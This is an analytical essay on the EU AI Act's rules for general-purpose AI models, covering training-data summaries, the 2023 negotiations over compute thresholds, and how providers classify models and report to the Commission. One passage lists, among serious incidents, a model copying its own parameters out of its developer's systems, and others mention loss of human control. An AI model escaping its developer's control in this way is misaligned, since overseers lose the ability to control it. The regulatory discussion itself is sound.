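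The Commission rejected a work-by-work list because it would go beyond a "summary". That is the more natural reading of the word, and Recital 107 calls for a text that is "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed" and that takes account of trade secrets. Yet the recital also says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and they can do little to enforce them if they cannot tell whether a developer used their work. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) describes the outcome as aggregate transparency rather than precise detail.

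Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little about their models. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, written while the template was still in preparation, describes them as increasingly reluctant to disclose their data. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the data set, the model's size and the training compute. How a company selects and mixes its data helps set its model apart, so the concern about trade secrets is legitimate, and the template leaves the exact mix confidential. But Bommasani and colleagues also note that copyrighted data may be a legal liability. A developer worried about being sued therefore has another reason to call its sources a trade secret.

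Not all providers agree. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post by Hugging Face, which develops models itself, supported a more comprehensive template from Mozilla and Open Future, which both campaign for openness online. Open models are central to Hugging Face's business, so it had less to lose. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* calls the official template a compromised first step and objects that models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Data protection gets less attention in this dispute than copyright. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* welcomes the template's questions about users' data but finds little else on the subject in the Commission's guidance or the industry code of practice.

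### How far published summaries meet the template

At first, the best-known developers published nothing that complied with it. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, although all three had come out after the duty took effect. OpenAI and Google had described the training data only very briefly, in other documents.

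Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched systematically for summaries the following month. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then found four from other developers and a similar document from Microsoft that did not carry the official title.

To grade these, they divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's contact details were there. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. The averages gave one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document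 for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about its data by stating that it follows all relevant laws. But Phi-4 was on the market before August 2025, so Microsoft did not yet have to provide a summary for it.

Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March that the leading developers had still not published any summaries of their training data. That changed as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries in early August, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models apparently lacked one.

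The summaries are mostly mediocre. Of the 64 with grades in December, only those from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha had an A or A+ for transparency. Aleph Alpha had been among the three lowest scorers on a very different test at Stanford in 2023. No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got more than a C+ for transparency. For usefulness, Google's got a C and those from the other three got a D+.

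These grades are an imperfect guide to legal compliance. Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose marks for omitting something the law does not require. A provider that trained only on licensed data can get an excellent grade while disclosing very little, because few of the questions apply to it. Mozilla funded the study and employs Gahntz, who had helped write the fuller template that the Commission did not adopt. The count of missing summaries is also preliminary, because one summary may cover several models if its contents would be identical. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol and do not know why.

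Some of the omissions are harder to excuse. In August, AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires this of any provider that scraped the web for training data. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and site owners need those names to block them. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves open whether they did. These providers did not properly fill in the existing template, so a stricter one would not by itself have prevented the omissions.

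The Commission has begun to act on this. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had approached developers that had not published the summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer a second formal request risks a fine.

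These requests may have contributed to the rise from 39 summaries to 80. In August, AI Accountability Lab had found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December it also had summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. But the total overstates the progress on new models, because 12 of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade in December came from Microsoft, and several of those were for old models such as Phi-1, whose summaries are not due until August 2027. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether it trained on a particular book or photograph. Even when a summary is complete, a rights holder who suspects that their work was used will still need mediation or a court.

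## Self-regulation against binding tiers: the negotiation of autumn 2023

The Parliament entered the trilogues wanting detailed duties for every foundation model, while the Council wanted the Commission to study the matter first. In December 2023 they agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for a few, identified mainly by their training compute. Neither institution had asked for this arrangement in its original position, and the compute test changed in nearly every draft.

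| Date in 2023 | Text | Test for extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Spanish presidency's outline | Training compute, with no figure yet |
| 5 November | Spanish presidency's draft | Left to the Commission, which would have 18 months to decide |
| 19 November | Commission's compromise | Training compute, at least at first |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency's text (document 16097/23) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or at least 10,000 business users |
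| 7 December | Trilogue compromise | More than 10^25 FLOP |

### The Spanish outline of October

The Commission raised the idea of tiers orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to press reports relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All foundation models would follow some good practices, such as documentation and testing, and some would face further requirements, such as outside audits. Gulf News noted that the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, similarly reserves its strictest rules for the largest platforms.

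Spain, which held the Council presidency at the time, drafted the compromises. Its outline of 17 October (Council of the EU document 13921/23) would have required developers of any foundation model to document the model and its training, test it on standard benchmarks and give information to downstream companies. Developers of "very capable" models would also have needed a system for assessing and reducing risks. Outside testers, vetted by a new AI Office, would have tried to make these models misbehave, and independent auditors would have checked the developers' compliance. Further rules would have covered general-purpose AI systems with very many users.

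None of these lists includes Article 28b's duty to use only well-governed data. The only data duties the presidency kept were on copyright, including a public summary of training content. The compromise had therefore dropped the Parliament's data duty while negotiators were still planning independent audits, a month before France, Germany and Italy set out their objections to regulating models.

The presidency defined very capable models as those that go beyond the state of the art and that people may not yet fully understand. It acknowledged that no tools existed to predict or measure their capabilities, so it chose training compute, which researchers had suggested as a proxy. It was fairly frank about the proxy's weakness, noting that the research was very recent and dealt only with large language models.

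It gave no figure for the compute threshold but proposed setting it to match the most capable models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the law would catch the leading models when it came into force. A developer above the threshold could try to show that its model was not very capable, and the AI Office could add a model that fell below it. Compute would serve as a stopgap until later legal acts established proper tests of capability, and the Commission would then adjust the threshold to fit those tests.

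The outline mentioned two other possible tests for models: the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model. The presidency did not expect the amount of training data to change much in the coming years, which was a poor forecast. Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model of 2023, had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 600-million-parameter model in the 2025 Guidelines trained on 36 trillion. For systems, the test was 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, the same numbers as in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant platforms.

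### Arguments over the test

The choice between compute and user numbers is partly about timing. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that graded developers in June 2023, preferred to measure impact. On 1 December it proposed that a model enter the upper tier once it had shown significant effects on society. The AI Office might judge this by the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, users of those applications or queries. The centre reasoned that governments should focus scrutiny where the impact is greatest.

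But a developer knows its training compute before release, whereas nobody can count customers until the model is in use. Users of open models are even harder to count, because anyone can copy the models. Stanford CRFM conceded this and suggested that downstream developers declare which models they use, as scientific papers cite their sources. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that wanted strict rules, defends compute as a practical way to gauge risk in advance, because it is hard to predict what people will do with a general-purpose model.

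European developers attacked the compute test. On 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue, Aleph Alpha and two other companies signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They argued that training compute neither affected a model's risk nor correlated with its capabilities, that lawmakers would constantly have to update the figure, and that developers could easily get around it. The claim about capabilities was far too strong. The signatories also seem to have been unsure what they were criticising, since they described FLOPS as a speed and associated it with ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips used for training. Their worry about updates was reasonable, and the presidency shared it.

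They accepted tiers but wanted them to depend on openness. Developers who published their model and its documentation would have no further duties, while closed developers would face outside testing and regular audits. This would have suited European companies that released their models openly, but it would also have exempted any open model, however dangerous.

The European consumer organisation BEUC had the opposite concern. It feared that only systems from very large companies would be adequately regulated, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

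### The breakdown in November

After the October trilogue an agreement seemed close. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and the main dispute was over who would define the most powerful ones. The Council wanted the Commission to define them by secondary legislation within 18 months. The Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, so that it could legislate on such an important question. This disagreement probably explains why the Act contains a numerical threshold.

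Then, at a technical meeting in the Council, several member states opposed any rules on foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left two hours early. Taylor Wessing dates the meeting to 9 November, but Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, recalled that it was on a Friday, which would be the 10th. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 10% at best.

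France and Germany led the opposition, and Italy joined them. They argued that the rules would hurt home-grown developers such as Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors that had far more money, data and computing power.

The other member states could not easily ignore France, Germany and Italy. A law needs the support of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and these three represent nearly half. A blocking minority must include at least four governments, so they needed only one more to block the Act.

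### What France, Germany and Italy proposed

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They endorsed the Act as a law on applications of AI, and argued that the risks lay in those applications rather than in the technology itself. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but for foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", drawing on principles that the G7 countries had agreed.

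Under the "mandatory self-regulation" proposed by France, Germany and Italy, every developer would have had to provide a model card, a document describing what the model can do, how it works and where its limits lie. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could have helped to write guidelines and checked the cards. Companies would have had an easy way to report developers that broke the code of conduct, and the authority would have made suspected violations public.

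There would have been no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, lawmakers could have introduced sanctions after a further impact assessment.

The governments objected to "un-tested norms", which was a fair description in autumn 2023. Article 28b required some qualities that nobody knew how to measure, and the Spanish outline relied on capability tests that did not yet exist. The governments also wanted Europe to produce companies that could carry its "voice and values" in the global race. A binding law written too early might have held those companies back without making anyone safer.

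Their opposition to tiers is harder to understand. They stated it in one sentence and gave no reason, although tiers would have favoured the companies they wanted to protect. The Future Society counted only six private companies with a model above 10^24 FLOP, and none of them was European. An upper tier starting at or above that level would at first have applied only to foreign competitors of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia quoted by Stanford CRFM, supported tiers because they would let rivals to the big companies emerge without onerous rules. Perhaps the three governments expected their companies to reach the upper tier soon, or did not want to concede that the law could regulate models at all.

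### The case for binding duties

The Parliament wanted the rules in the law itself. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading its work on the Act, acknowledged on 15 November that leaving foundation models to a future AI body and implementing acts might unblock the talks. But he said delegating was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

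The main argument for binding duties, which the Mozilla Foundation also made, was still that companies building on a model may be unable to fix its flaws. Under the three governments' plan, the firm with the recruitment program would have faced legal requirements and possible fines, while its supplier would at first have faced no fines and had no duty beyond the model card. Stanford CRFM added that large developers can often dictate contract terms, which makes it hard for customers to demand more.

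European industry was divided over how to regulate foundation models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements for the models. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include foundation model developers, opposed the two-tier plan. Companies that bought models had reason to want duties on the companies that sold them.

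The Future Society tried to show that compliance would cost little even under Article 28b, the strictest text in the negotiation. It estimated how much a developer would have to invest to build a model at each scale, then added the cost of tests, documentation and a quality management system.

| Training compute | Models already above this level | Investment per model | Share spent on compliance |
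|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10, from six companies | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2, one of them unconfirmed | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | €2 billion | 0.07% |

At 10^24 FLOP, the compliance cost comes to about €0.8 million. The percentages are a little too low, because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a developer can use again for its next model. The Future Society also left out the cost of Article 28b's data duty. Checking the sources of trillions of tokens for suitability and bias could have cost far more than the five extra staff for three months that it assumed for internal tests. Still, a company able to train at 10^25 FLOP could have afforded several times the estimated cost. The analysis is less reassuring for smaller developers, to whom Article 28b would also have applied, because some of the costs are fixed.

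### The texts on the table before the last trilogue

On 19 November, a day after the three governments circulated their paper, the Commission presented a compromise. It kept the tiers but adopted the model cards from their paper, and proposed codes of practice to help developers comply. According to Taylor Wessing, systemic risk would initially depend on computing power, and the text did not mention sanctions. The compromise replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term now in the Act. The text became the basis for the talks, although a technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

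Under Spain's text of 28 November (Council of the EU document 16097/23), a model would automatically enter the upper tier if it met either of two thresholds. The law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The provider could still argue that its model posed no systemic risk.

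The Commission could also designate other models. Under an annex, it had to consider training cost, benchmark results, the number of parameters, and the "quality or size of the data set". Good data, which in the 2021 draft had been a protection for the people affected by a system, was now a sign that a model might be powerful enough to need more supervision.

The duties were lighter than in October and no longer included testing by vetted outsiders or independent audits. Providers in the upper tier would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attacks and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. All providers would have to evaluate their models, document them, respect copyright and summarise their training content. Providers that followed a code approved by the Commission would be presumed to comply with the law. The presidency called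 the obligations "very limited" and asked the member states whether they could also accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk.

The member states approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reports.

### What each side gained and gave up

The last trilogue began on 6 December, and its first session ran for 22 hours. By the next day, negotiators had provisionally settled the rules on foundation models, on terms that Agence Europe described as close to the Commission's compromise. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing Euractiv's account of the text, reports that the compute threshold was now 10^25 FLOP and that the number of business users had moved to the annex of designation criteria.

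*Article 52a*, a post-deal version of the classification rule (unrelated to the Slovenian article with the same number), contains two smaller changes. The threshold now applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. The text of 28 November lacked that word, so a provider might have tried to stay under the threshold by treating each stage of training separately. The Commission would also change the threshold by delegated act, which the Parliament can block. The presidency had said it would insist on implementing acts, over which the member states have more influence.

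The Parliament obtained binding duties for models, fines for breaking them and a threshold in the law itself. In return, it gave up much of Article 28b, including the data duty, and accepted an exemption for open-source developers. A compromise on data had been available, since Stanford CRFM's proposal of 1 December kept the data duty for high-impact models in nearly the Parliament's own words.

France, Germany and Italy had to accept tiers, statutory duties and sanctions, but other parts of the outcome were closer to what they wanted. Codes of practice became a recognised way to show compliance, and the documentation that every provider must prepare resembles a long model card. The text of 28 November still included a duty to evaluate every model, but the final Act limits it to models with systemic risk. The Act's first year without sanctions for model providers is a little like the observation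 period the three countries had proposed, except that the power to fine then followed without a new law.

Industry groups remained unhappy. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, said negotiators had sacrificed future-proof legislation for a quick deal. It also warned that strict obligations would drive European AI companies and talent abroad (Fortune, 2023).

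### Why the number became 10^25

The presidency documented its reasons for using compute, but not for choosing 10^26 FLOP in November. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that a prominent July 2023 paper on the most advanced models had already given that figure as an example of a simple threshold for potentially dangerous capabilities. It also reports that the figures discussed in the trilogue ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

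In the meantime, the US government had also adopted the 10^26 figure. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to include the results of safety tests. The Spanish drafters may have taken their figure from the order or, just as plausibly, from the July paper. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

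The American threshold ended up ten times higher than the EU's, even though reporting a model to the government is a lighter burden than having to assess and reduce its risks. The order was meant for the next generation of models, since no known model had yet passed 10^26 operations. It also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, whereas the EU's presumption uses one figure for all types of data.

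After the deal, the Commission briefly explained the 10^25 threshold in its published questions and answers on the Act. The threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission considered extra duties for the providers of such models reasonable because nobody understood the models' capabilities well enough and they could pose systemic risks. This explains where the threshold was set, but not why negotiators abandoned a figure ten times higher within nine days.

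The most likely explanation for choosing a threshold of 10^25 over 10^26, though it is an inference, is that having enough business users no longer placed a model in the upper tier automatically. Under the text of 28 November, GPT-4 would probably have entered the tier by that route, whatever its training compute. Once user numbers became only a criterion for designation, a threshold of 10^26 would have left the tier empty until a larger model appeared or the Commission designated one. With a threshold of 10^25, the tier included at least one model from the start.

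The lower figure also removed an inconsistency in the November text. That text defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it set the threshold for presuming them at 10^26, which no existing model reached. The presumption therefore did not cover even the most advanced models, which met the definition. The higher figure fitted the October outline better, because Spain had then wanted to cover capabilities beyond the state of the art and models expected in 2024 and 2025.

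The Future Society recommended stricter duties for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. By its count, that threshold would have covered ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Baidu. Negotiators who had just overcome the objections of three large member states had an obvious reason to prefer a shorter list, but no document confirms that this determined the threshold they chose.

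All of this depended on estimates, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The Future Society put it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold and roughly a fifth of the American one. If the true figure had been less than half that estimate, GPT-4 would have fallen below the EU threshold, even though it had done more than any other model to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, on 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. It did not disclose the model's training compute either, which the research group Epoch AI later estimated at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

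## How compute classifies a model today

Negotiators settled on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023 using outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Providers must now calculate the training compute of their own models. If training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce language, images or video, the Commission will usually treat it as general-purpose, and the basic duties apply. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the upper-tier duties apply.

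### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no test that a provider could run. Recital 98 comes closer to one, because under it a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Self-supervised training uses raw data without human labels, for example by having the model predict the next token of a text.

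The European Commission's 2025 Guidelines set two conditions for classifying a model as general-purpose. Training must take more than 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to make images or video from text. The Commission thought it unworkable to list the tasks a model must be able to do, because general-purpose models vary so much. It gave language a special place because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

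Counting compute instead of parameters changes which models are covered. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters has nearly four times the recital's one billion, but it does not meet the new compute criterion because its training used only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters meets the criterion at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its provider trained it on much more text.

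The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. A dense model with a billion parameters would have reached that after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, whereas it now needs about 17 trillion. The Commission based the threshold on the compute typically used to train models of roughly that size, and several of its original examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP. It later dropped those because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover. Only one of the eight remaining examples is below 10^23 FLOP. The reason for dropping the others is sensible, but the choice of a few examples moved the threshold by a factor of ten.

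The Commission gives examples of models that were each trained for a single task using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model for playing chess or forecasting the weather fails the criterion because it generates no language, images or video. A model that transcribes speech generates text, so it meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged pictures or set lyrics to music.

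The exception also works in the other direction, so a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects both situations to be exceptional. Still, a small developer whose chatbot took 9 × 10^22 FLOP has to judge whether its model's range of tasks is wide enough, a vague test that the threshold was supposed to replace. The guidelines do not bind the developer, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

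### The presumption and the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the provision as it stood in July 2026, places a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to prove them.

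Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it. The European Commission had not adopted any such benchmarks or indicators when it published the 2025 Guidelines, so compute was the only part of the test that a provider could apply without arguing about what "most advanced" means.

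*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. Erben and colleagues had proposed nearly the same point, when a developer commits the resources. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it has been trained. The notification must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

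If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use. The Commission treats everything the same provider does to a model after the main training run starts, including updates after release, as part of one life cycle. A model could therefore cross the threshold a year after its launch. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which refers to computation used "prior to deployment". The Commission's approach does prevent a provider from staying under the threshold by releasing a model early and doing much of the training afterwards.

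There is also a notification gap for efficient developers. If a developer matched the best models with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would belong in the upper tier as soon as it had those capabilities, and Article 52 requires notification on the same condition. But the European Commission treats the compute threshold, together with a related rule for modified models, as the only trigger for notification. On that reading, the developer would have all the other upper-tier duties but would not have to tell the Commission that its model was in that tier. In practice, the Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it.

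### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the upper tier, but Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", where the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof.

The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission wants benchmark results to support this, or forecasts if training is not finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its number of parameters and training examples, and how they selected and processed the data. It will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a better chance with a model trained using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP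 than with one trained using 5 × 10^25. The argument is commercially awkward, since few companies want to document that their expensive new model will be less capable than the leading ones.

Strong safeguards don't exempt a model from being classified as having systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider has to keep managing, and the safeguards count towards that duty.

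A provider that contests the presumption must still comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear the provider's response.

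### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

The Act lists the criteria in an annex, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The first three are the number of parameters, the "quality or size of the data set", for example in tokens, and training compute, which can be indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training. These overlap a good deal, because the formula 6·P·D estimates training compute by multiplying parameters and tokens. The criteria that add the most information are the quality of the data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it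 can use and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under the Spanish text of November 2023, that number would have put a model in the upper tier automatically.

The annex gives no method for measuring data quality. Quality matters here because it makes models more capable, so a carefully filtered set of mathematics and code could count towards designation even if it would be useless for checking whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

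A provider can ask for a reassessment at least six months after its model is designated, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The duties apply from the moment the provider learns of the designation.

The Commission can also designate a model that passed the threshold if its provider failed to notify. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments since August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

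### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Under the Act, high-impact capabilities alone do not establish systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The market impact must come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, health, security or fundamental rights. Article 52 therefore lets a provider concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and still try to show that it presents no systemic risks. The Commission accepts that such cases may exist but gives no example.

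Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think it is a mistake to link systemic risk to capability. They start from finance, where the term refers to the breakdown of a whole system, such as a chain of bank failures, and where researchers study how institutions affect one another. They propose judging AI risks by four criteria, none of which depends on a model being the most advanced: the scale of the damage, whether it is collective, whether it may be irreversible, and whether failures can cascade through connected systems.

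In one of their examples, which resembles the recruitment program, hundreds of products rely on a leading language model that produces biased answers, so the same bias spreads through hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They argue that a compute threshold can miss a small model built into critical infrastructure and include a large one that hardly anybody uses. They also find that Annex XIII does not solve this problem, because designation still depends on a comparison with the most advanced models.

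Their argument is convincing for discrimination, where a mediocre model in wide use could do more damage than a highly capable one with few customers. It is weaker for some other risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's statement on the start of enforcement named cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Whether a model can break into computers or escape human control depends heavily on its capability, and a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough to cause harm. Reach also can't be measured before release, a practical drawback that came up in the 2023 negotiations.

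### Duties in the upper tier

Article 55 sets out the additional duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

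The European Commission considers that the duty to assess and mitigate risks applies continuously from the start of the main training run. It counts among serious incidents the theft of a model's parameters and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

Most of these duties are worded broadly, so providers need a way to know when they have done enough. They can sign the industry code of practice, and the European Commission will then mainly check whether they follow it. Providers that do not sign have to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and can expect more questions. Official technical standards would give stronger protection, because a provider that met them would be presumed to comply. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

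The European Commission can now evaluate models, demand information, impose fines, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The formal requests of August 2026 included extra questions about Article 55 for providers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler, who represents model providers before the AI Office. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, reports from downstream companies, and whistleblowing.

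The firm with the recruitment program can therefore complain about its supplier, but it must allege a breach of the Act. A provider of a general-purpose model does not breach the Act merely by using biased training data.

### What goes into the count

A provider has to count different compute for the two thresholds. For 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25 FLOP, the Act refers to cumulative compute, and Recital 111 extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. As a general rule, the Commission counts any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives examples rather than a complete list because techniques change quickly.

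| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes | Updates the parameters |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed all the samples to select the good ones |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
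| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | Only people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts even for samples the provider discards, which can add a lot to the total. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. If a provider uses a dense model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains another model of the same size on the best trillion, generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training takes about 6 operations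 per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the selected trillion. The provider therefore has to count more than three times as much compute for generating the data as for training on it.

On a literal reading of the exclusion for public data, a provider could publish the trillion tokens and leave the 2 × 10^24 FLOP out of its total. This may not happen often, because its competitors could then use the data too.

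Distillation is a more important exclusion. It trains a small model, the student, to imitate the output of a larger one, the parent. A student that took 10^24 FLOP to train may inherit much of the ability of a parent that took 10^26, but the parent's training compute does not count towards the student's total. Only the compute used to generate private text for the student does. One argument for this rule is that counting the parent in full would put every student of a very large model in the upper tier, however weak the student. But the rule also means that the total can seriously understate the compute that contributed to a small model. By contrast, if a provider merges existing models by building their weights into a new one, the Commission does count the compute that trained them.

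The total also excludes compute used for reward models, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Compute used to generate those answers probably counts, since they are private synthetic data on which the model then trains, but the Commission does not expressly address this case. The question matters because current models generate very large numbers of such answers while learning to reason.

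A study by Erben and colleagues, one of six that outside experts wrote to help the Commission apply the rules on general-purpose models, recommends a narrower definition than the Commission's. It would count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions under clear criteria. The Commission also counts compute that improved the model in other ways. Generating synthetic text updates no parameters, so on a literal reading the study's definition would need a separate rule to count it, while the Commission's covers it without one.

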